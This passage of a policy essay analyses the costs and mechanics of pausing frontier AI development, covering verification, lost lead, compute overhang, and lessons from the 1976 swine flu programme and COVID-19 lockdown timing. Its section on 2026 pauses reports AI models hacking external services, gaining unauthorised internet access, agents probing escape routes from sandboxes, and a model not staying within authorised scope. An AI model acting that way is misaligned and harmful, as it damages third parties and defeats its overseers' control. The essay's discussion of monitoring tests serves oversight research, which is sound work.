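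A less drastic order would suspend only the research. Chan and colleagues want data-centre operators and AI companies to help develop ways to pause particular research workloads, which would let customers keep using existing models. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research workloads from customer use.

Inspectors can't yet reliably verify how AI developers use their computing power. METR had planned to verify how much of its computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues note that the check was dropped partway through the assessment. If evaluators working inside a cooperative company don't complete such a check, inspectors in a rival country will find it harder. Chan and colleagues are still asking governments to fund research into verification, so people hope for better methods but haven't measured progress toward them.

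AI could help with both oversight and diplomacy. It already does most of the reviewing inside companies, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has found a way to make such oversight reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could examine two countries' secrets, report only the terms of a deal and forget everything else. The hardest part may be getting both countries to trust the negotiators.

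New laws could also help. Two bills before the US Congress would create emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the secretary of homeland security, and the FRONTIER Act would give them to the secretary of commerce. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

### How to measure leverage

Most of the available numbers measure something related to leverage, not leverage itself.

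| Influence on leverage | Evidence so far | A more useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can refuse | 5.7 agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | How long research continues when people stop giving input |
| People's understanding | About one transcript in a million reviewed at Anthropic | The share of deliberately planted flaws that reviewers find |
| Better algorithms | Training efficiency doubles in about 4.5 months | The fewest chips that could train a dangerous model |
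| Open-weight models | A lag of about four months | The lag behind companies' unreleased models |
| Dependence | Spending as a share of GDP | The losses when a widely used model goes offline |
| Concentrated power | Argument only | The share of frontier computing power that one owner controls |
| Public alarm | Mostly argument | Support for a halt when people know its price |
| Verification | Methods still in development | The share of hidden training runs that inspectors find in tests |

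Pistillo and colleagues propose several tests. A company could plant flaws in its AI agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already does something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds. A company could also publish a list of decisions that only people may make, then slip bad proposals from AI agents into the process and count how many the managers reject.

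Another measure is how soon people fix a problem after an agent causes it. In one case at OpenAI, monitors took up to 15 minutes to flag the behaviour, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. That may be quick enough for a single problem. But if an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff continued to review 50 a week, reviewing them all would take almost two years.

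These tests measure a company's control over its agents. Officials could test a government's control over the company with an unannounced drill in which they order the company to suspend one research workload. Inspectors would time how long the chips took to stop and check whether the work had moved to another data centre.

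## What a pause costs in delayed benefits, lost lead and overhang

A government that can stop AI development still has to decide whether stopping would do more good than harm. The threshold example assumed that delay is as bad as 1 percentage point of catastrophe risk and that a false alarm does lasting harm equal to another 5 points, but both numbers were made up. Apart from any loss of credibility, a pause does harm mainly by delaying benefits, shrinking a lead over competitors and letting unused computing power accumulate.

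### Benefits that arrive late

Bostrom's argument for speed is based on 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. A one-year delay could lead to that many additional deaths only if the delayed models would have prevented all deaths from the day they arrived. If they would have prevented 1 percent of deaths, the delay would lead to about 620,000 more. The delay may also hold up a new drug by less than a year, because clinical trials take a long time and researchers can use today's models to look for drugs.

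The financial cost of a pause depends mostly on how much AI speeds up economic growth. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If better models would add one percentage point to annual growth, a year's delay would lower output by about $1.2 trillion a year until the economy caught up. If they would raise growth from about 2 percent now to the 10 percent in Jones's thought experiment, the loss would be nearly $10 trillion a year. The loss would be far smaller if Narayanan is right that AI's effects will take decades. Delay is therefore most expensive if AI is about to become extremely powerful, which is also when a pause might prevent the most harm.

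During a pause, people would keep the models they already have, and Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much they would miss. He assumes that the value of AI services rises with the square root of the model's quality times the computing power that serves customers. Quality increases tenfold over the takeoff but only doubles in the first 12 months. The table shows how a halt during those months would change the value of AI services in the first year. The figures are calculated from Gan's assumptions and leave out any catastrophe.

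| Computing power during a 12-month halt | Change in first-year value for customers |
|---|---|
| Customers keep their usual 45 percent, and the total keeps growing | −14% |
| Customers get all of it, and the total keeps growing | +28% |
| Operators switch off 80 percent of the chips and customers get the rest | −43% |

In the second row, customers gain if they can use more than twice as much computing power, because what is freed from research then more than makes up for the missing improvements. The third row is relevant to international pauses because, as the AI Futures Project warns, without preparation each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to satisfy the other.

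The larger loss comes in the second year. Without a halt, the takeoff would finish in the middle of that year and customers would get the best models then. After a halt, it finishes near the end of the year, so customers lose about 38 percent of the year's value. From the third year on they lose nothing. Over five years, the loss in the first row is only about 2 percent, because services are worth much more in the later years. Customers can lose more under a strict risk ceiling, since safety research may need their share of the computing power too.

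If the alarm is false, the pause postpones a year of ordinary improvement. With no takeoff under way, the second year would not have brought a burst of progress.

A pause would be harder on AI companies than on their customers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company that can still sell its existing models has some income to pay for that computing power, but that income may not be enough if the company placed its orders expecting to have much better models.

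### The American lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training their models on the outputs of American ones and by using algorithms that Americans discovered, and they would have less and less left to copy once the Americans stopped.

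Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes this with a formula. Let δ be the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Let u be its progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, it catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ

months. This is (1 + u) · ln(1 + u)/u times as long as its original lag. For a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, u is about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80 percent of its progress. If it were only four months behind, copying would have to supply 94 percent.

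Nobody has measured this percentage directly. If Chinese companies relied almost entirely on their own research, u would be close to zero and a six-month lag would take about six months to close, which is how long Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to need. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is therefore only as reliable as its belief that Chinese companies depend heavily on American work.

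The lead also depends on chips. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Export controls on chips could therefore help the US keep more of its lead during a pause, although they might also make China less willing to join one.

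Slowing down shrinks the lead more gradually than halting does. In the same model, the leader stays ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own, which is about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. By Gan's square-root rule, the leader can maintain that speed by using only about 0.9 percent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But its lead still shrinks at that speed, and if it uses only 0.5 percent, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months.

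### Pausing alone, as a country or by agreement

A company that pauses alone may lose years of progress and its lead without making anyone safer, as *Who Can Say No?* points out. Domestic and foreign rivals can both use the time to catch up. A national pause stops every company in the country but still gives foreign companies that time.

The AI Futures Project gives several reasons why a national pause might set the United States back less than it seems to. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might deliver better models to China. A country that used a pause to improve its security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. China might also decide to slow down, and if it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead.

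The last point assumes that the government would notice in time and act quickly. The design of the slowdown also matters. In Gan's model, when the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling or a lag on the models used for research lowers the leader's risk of catastrophe but raises the world's. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly and avoids this problem.

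An agreed international pause keeps the gap between countries the same, as long as every country complies. Such agreements are difficult but have precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

In Gan's model, an agreement adds little safety if the pause lasts only a year. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27 percent. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer without anyone being overtaken. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to about 7 percent, assuming that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff. If the other country's takeoff instead continues to the end, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent. The case for giving up a lead through an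 agreement therefore depends heavily on which assumption holds.

### How a compute overhang shortens the takeoff

In Gan's scenario, developers halt for a year just as a takeoff begins, while factories keep delivering chips. The developers resume with four times as much computing power, which doubles the speed of their research.

Without a halt, growth in computing power doubles research speed every 12 months. The amount of research done by month t is therefore proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. An undisturbed takeoff lasts 18 months, so it requires 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83 units of research. Better models also speed up research, but they do so equally at each level of capability with or without a halt, so this effect cancels out. After the halt, research starts at twice the speed and the takeoff ends when

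2 · (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives t = 11.2 months, so the halt and the takeoff together last 23.2 months. A 12-month halt therefore delays the finish by only about 5.2 months. The same arithmetic gives the results for halts of other lengths.

| Length of halt | Length of takeoff afterwards | Delay to the finish | Time for the second half of the capability gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | none | 2.9 months |
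| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 0.8 months |

Because of the overhang, a pause delays the benefits that depend on the end of the takeoff by five months instead of twelve. But the overhang also leaves people less time to react in the final stretch, where Gan puts three-quarters of the danger.

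A faster takeoff after a pause can lower the overall risk by reducing state risk, which builds up with time spent at dangerous capability levels. Gan considers a 12-month halt at the start during which nobody learns anything about safety. The wait adds only 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, because early models are fairly safe, and the faster takeoff then removes 0.20. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. Under the same assumptions, a halt that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because developers spend the year with a much more dangerous model.

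However, this result assumes that the step risk of each advance doesn't depend on speed. If making an advance 50 percent faster also made it 50 percent riskier, the faster takeoff would add about 0.29 to the cumulative hazard, and the halt would raise the probability of catastrophe by nearly 3 percentage points. People who fear an overhang and people who dismiss it may therefore disagree mainly about whether speed makes each advance more dangerous.

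Extra chips also make it easier to cheat on an agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. If it waits a year before resuming, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. This gives the leading country less time to discover the breach and respond, so inspections have to be more intensive. In Gan's example, inspections become too expensive for the agreement to hold after about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months.

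### Can people avoid an overhang?

One way to reduce the overhang is to limit hardware as well. If computing power stopped growing during the 12-month halt, the takeoff would last 18 months once it resumed. If computing power grew at half its usual rate, the takeoff would last about 14.4 months. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder", and its plan for an international agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither side would have a large stockpile if the agreement collapsed. The project considers this less important for a national pause, which can last only a year or so.

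Limiting hardware would increase customers' first-year loss from 14 to 41 percent if the total stopped growing and they kept their usual share. A hardware limit also wouldn't prevent every kind of overhang. Finke notes that better data and algorithms continue to improve AI under a limit on computing power. During a pause, companies could prepare data for later training, and engineers could find ways to run models more efficiently.

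Developers could also resume gradually. After a year's halt in Gan's scenario, a company could match its original research speed with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. The takeoff would again last 18 months, and the company could use the spare computing power for safety research or customers. If developers do safety research during the halt, a gradual restart leaves a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A similar halt followed by a restart at the usual half leaves a 20 percent risk, compared with 75 percent without a halt. So in this scenario, the overhang cancels only a small part of the safety gained from a productive pause.

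With a gradual restart, the finish comes a full 12 months late. Companies must also hold back when they have been waiting for a year and have the most computing power to use. A company would find it hard to keep to one-eighth speed if its rivals returned to full speed.

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example. His finding is a reason to doubt that progress always jumps back to its old trend after an interruption. It is weaker evidence about AI, because few other technologies have had an input that quadrupled every year and could be used almost immediately.

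### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026 after security failures rather than signs of a takeoff. OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack in which its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

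OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August after setting stricter safety and security requirements. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products had continued during the pause, so most customers had little reason to notice it.

The clearest possible downside was a later release of Astra, which was OpenAI's next model at the time. On 7 August the company slowed Astra's development because of the model's cyber capabilities, which could have delayed its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The release began on 3 September, as AFP reported. OpenAI hadn't given a clear date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much the slowdown delayed the release, if at all.

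OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those 11 days, teams of AI agents tried to escape from OpenAI's restricted environments and found several ways to reach the internet. The company fixed those weaknesses and barred internet access before resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. This was a useful result for such a short pause, but three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood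 Research, another AI safety group, disclosed further vulnerabilities they had found earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

These pauses were too short to show much about the downsides of a long one. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a one-year lead. Under the assumptions of Gan's scenario, a two-week halt at the start of a takeoff would delay its end by only about five days. But the pauses do show that a large company can stop some of its most important work at short notice and start again, at least when it chooses the terms itself.

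Anthropic's interruptions were narrower. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post, so the interruptions didn't visibly stop its model releases.

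OpenAI later dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers lose more from this decision than from either training pause, since they don't get the model at all. But withholding the model from the public would do little to slow a takeoff unless OpenAI also stopped using it in its own research.

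## Swine flu in 1976 and the price of a false alarm

On 24 March 1976, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American against swine flu. Doctors had found thirteen soldiers with the disease, all at one army base. By mid-December, health workers had vaccinated more than 40 million people and no pandemic had appeared. The government then stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to be paralysing a small number of people.

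*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decisions from files and interviews. Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, had asked for the study. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is by two of the people responsible. David Sencer had directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and Donald Millar had managed the programme there, so they were defending their own work, but they also criticise parts of it.

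### The odds that nobody stated

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, came down with flu. Most had that winter's ordinary strain, but a few had swine flu, including one who died after an overnight hike while ill. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread from person to person. Neustadt and Fineberg say it may have infected as many as 500 recruits, while Sencer and Millar say more than 200. But investigators found no spread in the surrounding towns, at other army camps or abroad.

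The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members didn't give odds at the meeting, but they later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2 and 20 percent. By then they knew that the pandemic hadn't come, so they may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were.

The danger sounded worse each time somebody passed it on. Sencer's memo of 13 March called a swine flu epidemic a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". No committee member had predicted anything like that. Even if a pandemic came, it would probably have been much milder than the one in 1918. A 2 percent chance of a pandemic and a 2 percent chance that it would be as severe as the one in 1918 give a combined chance of 1 in 2,500.

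Sencer and Millar say the CDC had deliberately played down 1918 and that Mathews's department brought it up. But the 1918 death toll was the second item in Sencer's own list of facts.

Ford heard that the probability was "unknown". He assembled a group of leading scientists, asked for a show of hands and then asked for objections. Nobody spoke, though one person there later regretted not telling him to wait for evidence of a real threat. A range of 2 to 20 percent would have been much more useful than "unknown", because Ford could have asked what would raise or lower it.

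### Making the vaccine and injecting it

Only ordering the vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If farmers then slaughtered the roosters as usual, production couldn't restart for several months. But vaccinations couldn't begin before the summer, so the government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it.

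Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, wanted it to consider storing the vaccine. According to a reporter who was there, he asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead, but got no answer. Sencer's memo then combined manufacture, planning and vaccination into a single "go or no go" decision, due within two weeks. Paul O'Neill, a senior budget official, remembered thinking, "So why decide twice?"

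Neustadt and Fineberg list "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's main faults. They also criticize officials for not preparing to reconsider.

The CDC had a serious argument against storing the vaccine. People need about two weeks to become immune after an injection. The agency expected a pandemic virus to spread widely in less than two months, while most vaccination campaigns would take two or three. Others thought the country could move faster. One state health commissioner said that within six weeks his state could reach everybody it was ever going to reach. Neustadt and Fineberg found only one written staff study of the question, and it assumed that emergency clinics would close one day a week.

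A rough calculation shows how much depended on speed. Suppose that vaccinating 200 million people in advance would save 50,000 lives in a pandemic, a tenth of the American toll in 1918, and that the vaccine would kill 100 people. The 50,000 figure is invented, and the 100 is based on a risk that officials estimated only after the programme had stopped. Storing the vaccine and waiting would avoid the 100 deaths if no pandemic came, but would save fewer people if one did. The table shows how effective a stored vaccine would have to be for waiting to result in fewer deaths on average.

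| Chance of a pandemic | Share of the 50,000 lives that a stored vaccine must still save |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99% |
| 2% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 60% |
| 0.2% | less than 1% |

Vaccinating early was therefore defensible at the odds the committee members had in mind in March, even allowing for a side effect they didn't expect. It became much harder to defend as months passed without another outbreak. The government didn't have to make a final decision in March, and the better choice could easily have been different by October.

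### Why the programme kept going

By June the case for storing the vaccine had become stronger. Trials showed that one dose didn't work well in children, who had been the main spreaders of flu in earlier pandemics. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had stood beside Ford at the March announcement, now wanted to store the doses and train volunteers to inject them quickly if the virus returned. The CDC and most of its advisers still preferred to vaccinate in advance. Several state officials said their plans were too far along to change.

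A dispute over legal liability then stopped the programme for much of the summer. In 1974 a court had upheld a $200,000 award against a vaccine manufacturer, and insurers now refused to cover the companies making swine flu vaccine. They feared large awards and the expense of defending huge numbers of baseless claims. Without insurance, the manufacturers wouldn't bottle the vaccine. The health department had negotiated with the manufacturers but had never spoken to the insurers.

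On 19 July, Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. His chief health official, Theodore Cooper, said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt the odds were falling every week, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability described as "unknown" can't fall. Ford took Cooper's answer as a reason to continue.

Congress might still have let the programme lapse. But at the start of August, people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unidentified respiratory disease. For four days swine flu was a possible cause. The illness was in fact what is now called Legionnaires' disease, but the scare helped revive a bill that made the federal government responsible for handling claims. Ford signed it on 12 August, and vaccination began on 1 October instead of in July as planned.

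Ten days later, three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Nine states suspended their programmes. Millar explained that among people aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day. If a million people of that age had an injection, 100 or more would die within a day by coincidence. The CDC had expected such deaths but hadn't prepared the public for them, partly because officials feared that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

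In late November, doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early figures suggested that vaccination raised the risk, and Ford agreed to suspend the programme on 16 December. By January the CDC's data put the risk at about eleven times the normal level, though *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* gives about seven. The danger to each person was still small, about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death. For 40 million people, that meant about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

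A risk of that size would hardly have mattered if swine flu had been spreading, but because it wasn't, the vaccine had no benefit to offset the risk.

### Wrong or only unlucky?

Sencer and Millar think that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. The virus was new to most people and had spread from person to person, and there was, unusually, enough time to make a vaccine before the flu season. They put the direct cost at $137 million (less than $500 million in 2006 money), which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who had urged immediate vaccination, defended that advice in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* as reasonable given the science available at the time, even though the pandemic never came.

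The opposite answer is that they could have avoided the mistake with what they already knew. Alexander had asked the right question before the decision. Other countries were more cautious on the same evidence: Britain planned a small stockpile and vaccination for high-risk groups, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating only half the population. Even Sencer and Millar write that the decision to begin vaccination because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate".

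Ordering the vaccine was a good decision with an unlucky result, since a delay could have made protection impossible. Promising in March to inject everybody was a mistake, even though vaccinating in advance might have turned out to be best. The government gave up the chance to use six months of evidence and gained almost nothing, because nearly all the preparations could have gone ahead without the promise. Sencer and Millar acknowledge that Ford's personal sponsorship made it even harder to change course.

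### Did people stop believing warnings?

Critics called the programme a fiasco, and many people have since treated it as proof that a false alarm destroys trust. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals* describes a loss of public confidence and lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines, but its account of 1976 gives no measurement of either. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was probably small and might even have been positive, since millions may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time, though they added that "on this nobody has good information". They were much surer about doctors, journalists and politicians in Washington, who overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a failure.

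The figures from 1976 don't settle what effect a false alarm has. In August, 53 percent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they intended to be vaccinated. That share gradually fell after the Pittsburgh deaths, yet the number of people vaccinated each week rose from 2.4 million to 6.4 million by mid-November, as more states got their programmes running. Pittsburgh itself vaccinated nearly 43 percent of its adults, compared with 23 percent in Philadelphia. These figures also concern fear of the vaccine during the programme. Researchers would need to know how people responded to the next warning.

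That warning came in late January 1977, when the ordinary Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only available vaccine against it was mixed with the suspended swine flu vaccine. Califano held an open meeting of experts, with television cameras present, and on 8 February released the mixture for people at high risk. Newspapers that had criticised Ford's programme praised the decision. So the false alarm didn't prevent officials from acting two months later, though they asked for much less and showed the public how they decided.

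Better evidence about repeated false alarms comes from weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. This is the most direct evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths, though places differ in ways that a statistical model may miss.

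*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which volunteers used forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling volunteers the probability of freezing helped more, making them more likely to follow the advice and better at deciding.

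Other researchers have found little effect. In *"Cry Wolf" Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed residents of the southeastern United States, where tornadoes are common. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. People may misreport what they do, so the survey doesn't refute Simmons and Sutter, who counted deaths and injuries. But it suggests that many people don't keep an accurate tally of false alarms.

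None of these studies measures the effect of a single, very expensive false alarm, such as an unnecessary AI pause. People may remember a year without new models even if they would forget a cancelled picnic. They might also forgive a pause more easily if its supporters had said beforehand that it would probably prove unnecessary.

The threshold credence depends heavily on how much a false alarm reduces people's willingness to pause later. The earlier example counted the lasting harm from a false alarm as 5 points of catastrophe risk, which raised the threshold from 3 to 15 percent. Now assume a 20 percent chance that a real takeoff comes later, and that a pause would then reduce catastrophe risk by 34 points. If a false alarm made people 10 percentage points less likely to pause the next time, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 34, or about 0.7 points, and the threshold would be about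 5 percent. For lost trust alone to account for all 5 points, the false alarm would have to reduce the chance of a later pause by 74 percentage points. The evidence from 1976 and from tornado warnings doesn't suggest an effect that large, although a false alarm could do lasting harm in other ways, such as losing a lead.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many well-known researchers and business leaders signed it, but the leading developers did not pause.

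Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, with hindsight, the letter "seems premature", because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. They published this version of their paper in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even so, three years had passed without the kind of disaster the signatories feared, and a six-month pause in 2023 would have ended long before the present signs of acceleration appeared.

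As with swine flu, a good outcome doesn't prove the warning was unreasonable. The letter argued that developers should be confident that a powerful system's risks are manageable before they build it. Someone who accepts that principle could have supported a pause in 2023 while expecting nothing terrible to happen. But the signatories, like the flu experts, didn't say how likely they thought a disaster was, so nobody can check whether three years without one should count heavily against them.

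Some supporters of a pause accept that pausing in 2023 might have looked pointless and made people less willing to pause again, but they think a pause in 2026 is unlikely to have that effect. The evidence of danger is stronger now, but the next pause could still be a false alarm.

The aftermath of the 2023 letter offers only weak evidence about trust. Tech Trenches dismissed Amodei's recent delay as more of the same, which is how people would react if earlier warnings had worn out their patience. But many employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in 2026, and several company heads now want to slow down, so the 2023 letter evidently didn't make later warnings impossible to believe. Researchers could measure its effect by reminding a random half of survey respondents about it, then asking all of them how seriously they take a current warning. They would still learn only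 about the effect of a failed request for a pause, since nobody has lived through a general pause that proved unnecessary.

Other advocates argue that an early pause would make later ones easier, because people would see that stopping is possible and governments would have built the means to do it. The swine flu programme gives this some support. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, American officials had mostly planned for pandemics only after a new virus appeared. The 1976 programme left a much better system for detecting side effects, and Califano's staff handled the next decision more openly. OpenAI likewise stopped training a second time within two months of its first pause.

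But practice makes officials better at carrying out a pause, and doesn't necessarily make the public more willing to accept one. People who think the first pause was useless will resist a second, and opponents will have had time to organise, as arguments over COVID-19 restrictions suggest. An early pause is most likely to help later ones if its supporters say at the start what they expect to learn and what would persuade them to end it.

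The 2023 letter asked developers to stop at once, while the 2026 letter asked governments to develop the ability to slow AI down. The second request is closer to ordering a vaccine without committing to use it. Developing that ability is the urgent part, as ordering the vaccine was, because the preparations take so long.

Governments would need to guard against two problems from 1976. First, preparations can be hard to abandon once they are under way. State officials resisted Sabin's plan because they had already organised mass vaccination, and an agency created to enforce a pause might be just as reluctant to leave its powers unused. Second, a company that nobody has consulted can delay the whole plan. An order to halt training could start disputes over who pays for idle data centres and broken contracts, so governments would do better to negotiate with the insurers, lenders and chip owners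 before they need to give the order.

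## COVID-19 in 2020 and the price of delay

Unlike the pandemic that American officials feared in 1976, COVID-19 did arrive, and most governments restricted contact between people only after the virus had spread widely. Researchers have since tried to estimate how many deaths the same measures would have prevented if they had begun a week or two earlier.

Delay did so much harm because infections grew exponentially. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average before governments intervened. At that rate, cases grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3)) and 25-fold in two weeks, so a week's delay could turn 100 cases into 500.

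Delay also makes restrictions last longer, because infections usually fall more slowly than they rise. Suppose cases double every 3 days without restrictions and halve every 14 days under them. Undoing each day of delay then takes nearly five days of restrictions (14/3).

### What officials could see

Case counts in March 2020 showed the epidemic as it had been more than a week earlier. In the UK, most people with symptoms got a test only if they went to hospital. Hospital patients had typically developed symptoms about five days after infection and arrived about five days later. Pellis and colleagues found that new measures usually made no visible difference to case numbers for at least nine days, during which cases could grow eightfold. That is roughly what happened after 13 March, when the British government told people with symptoms to stay at home. Officials who waited to see whether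 a mild measure had worked could therefore have had eight times as many cases by the time they tried a stronger one.

They could also misjudge the speed of the epidemic. Early studies, which relied heavily on data from China, put the doubling time at five to seven days. At that rate, a week's delay would have multiplied cases by only 2 to 2.6. By the end of March, data from several European countries pointed to much faster growth.

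Quicker measurement would have helped a great deal. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that adjusts its restrictions in response to case counts. In the simulation, cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 percent and allowed slightly milder restrictions on average.

Waiting for more information can be worthwhile, as it can be for a forest owner who will learn next year what the forest is worth. But *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to learn about the disease before a decision is necessary.

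### How many deaths a week's delay caused

In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled the epidemic in more than 3,000 American counties. They used reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements to estimate how easily the virus spread on each day from 15 March to 3 May. They then shifted that sequence one or two weeks earlier and ran the model again. In the preliminary version, from May 2020, a one-week shift prevented about 35,000 deaths by 3 May, or 54 percent of the reported total (95 percent interval 44 to 64 percent).

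The best-known estimate of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented in England comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by Baroness Hallett. The British government advised people to limit social contact from 16 March 2020 and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, from November 2025, concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July, a reduction of 48 percent. The percentage comes from a paper by Knock and colleagues and from the evidence of Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London.

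*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gives a larger estimate of 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June. It also estimates that the country could have spent 35 days in full lockdown instead of 69. Each day of delay therefore added almost five days of lockdown, which is close to the simple calculation above.

| Outcome | Source | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
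|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the United States by 3 May | Pei and colleagues, preliminary version | −54% | −89% |
| Deaths in the New York area by 3 May | Pei and colleagues, preliminary version | −86% | −98% |
| Deaths in England by 1 July | UK Covid-19 Inquiry, from Ferguson's evidence | −48% | no figure |
| Confirmed cases in England by 1 June | *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* | −74% | −93% |

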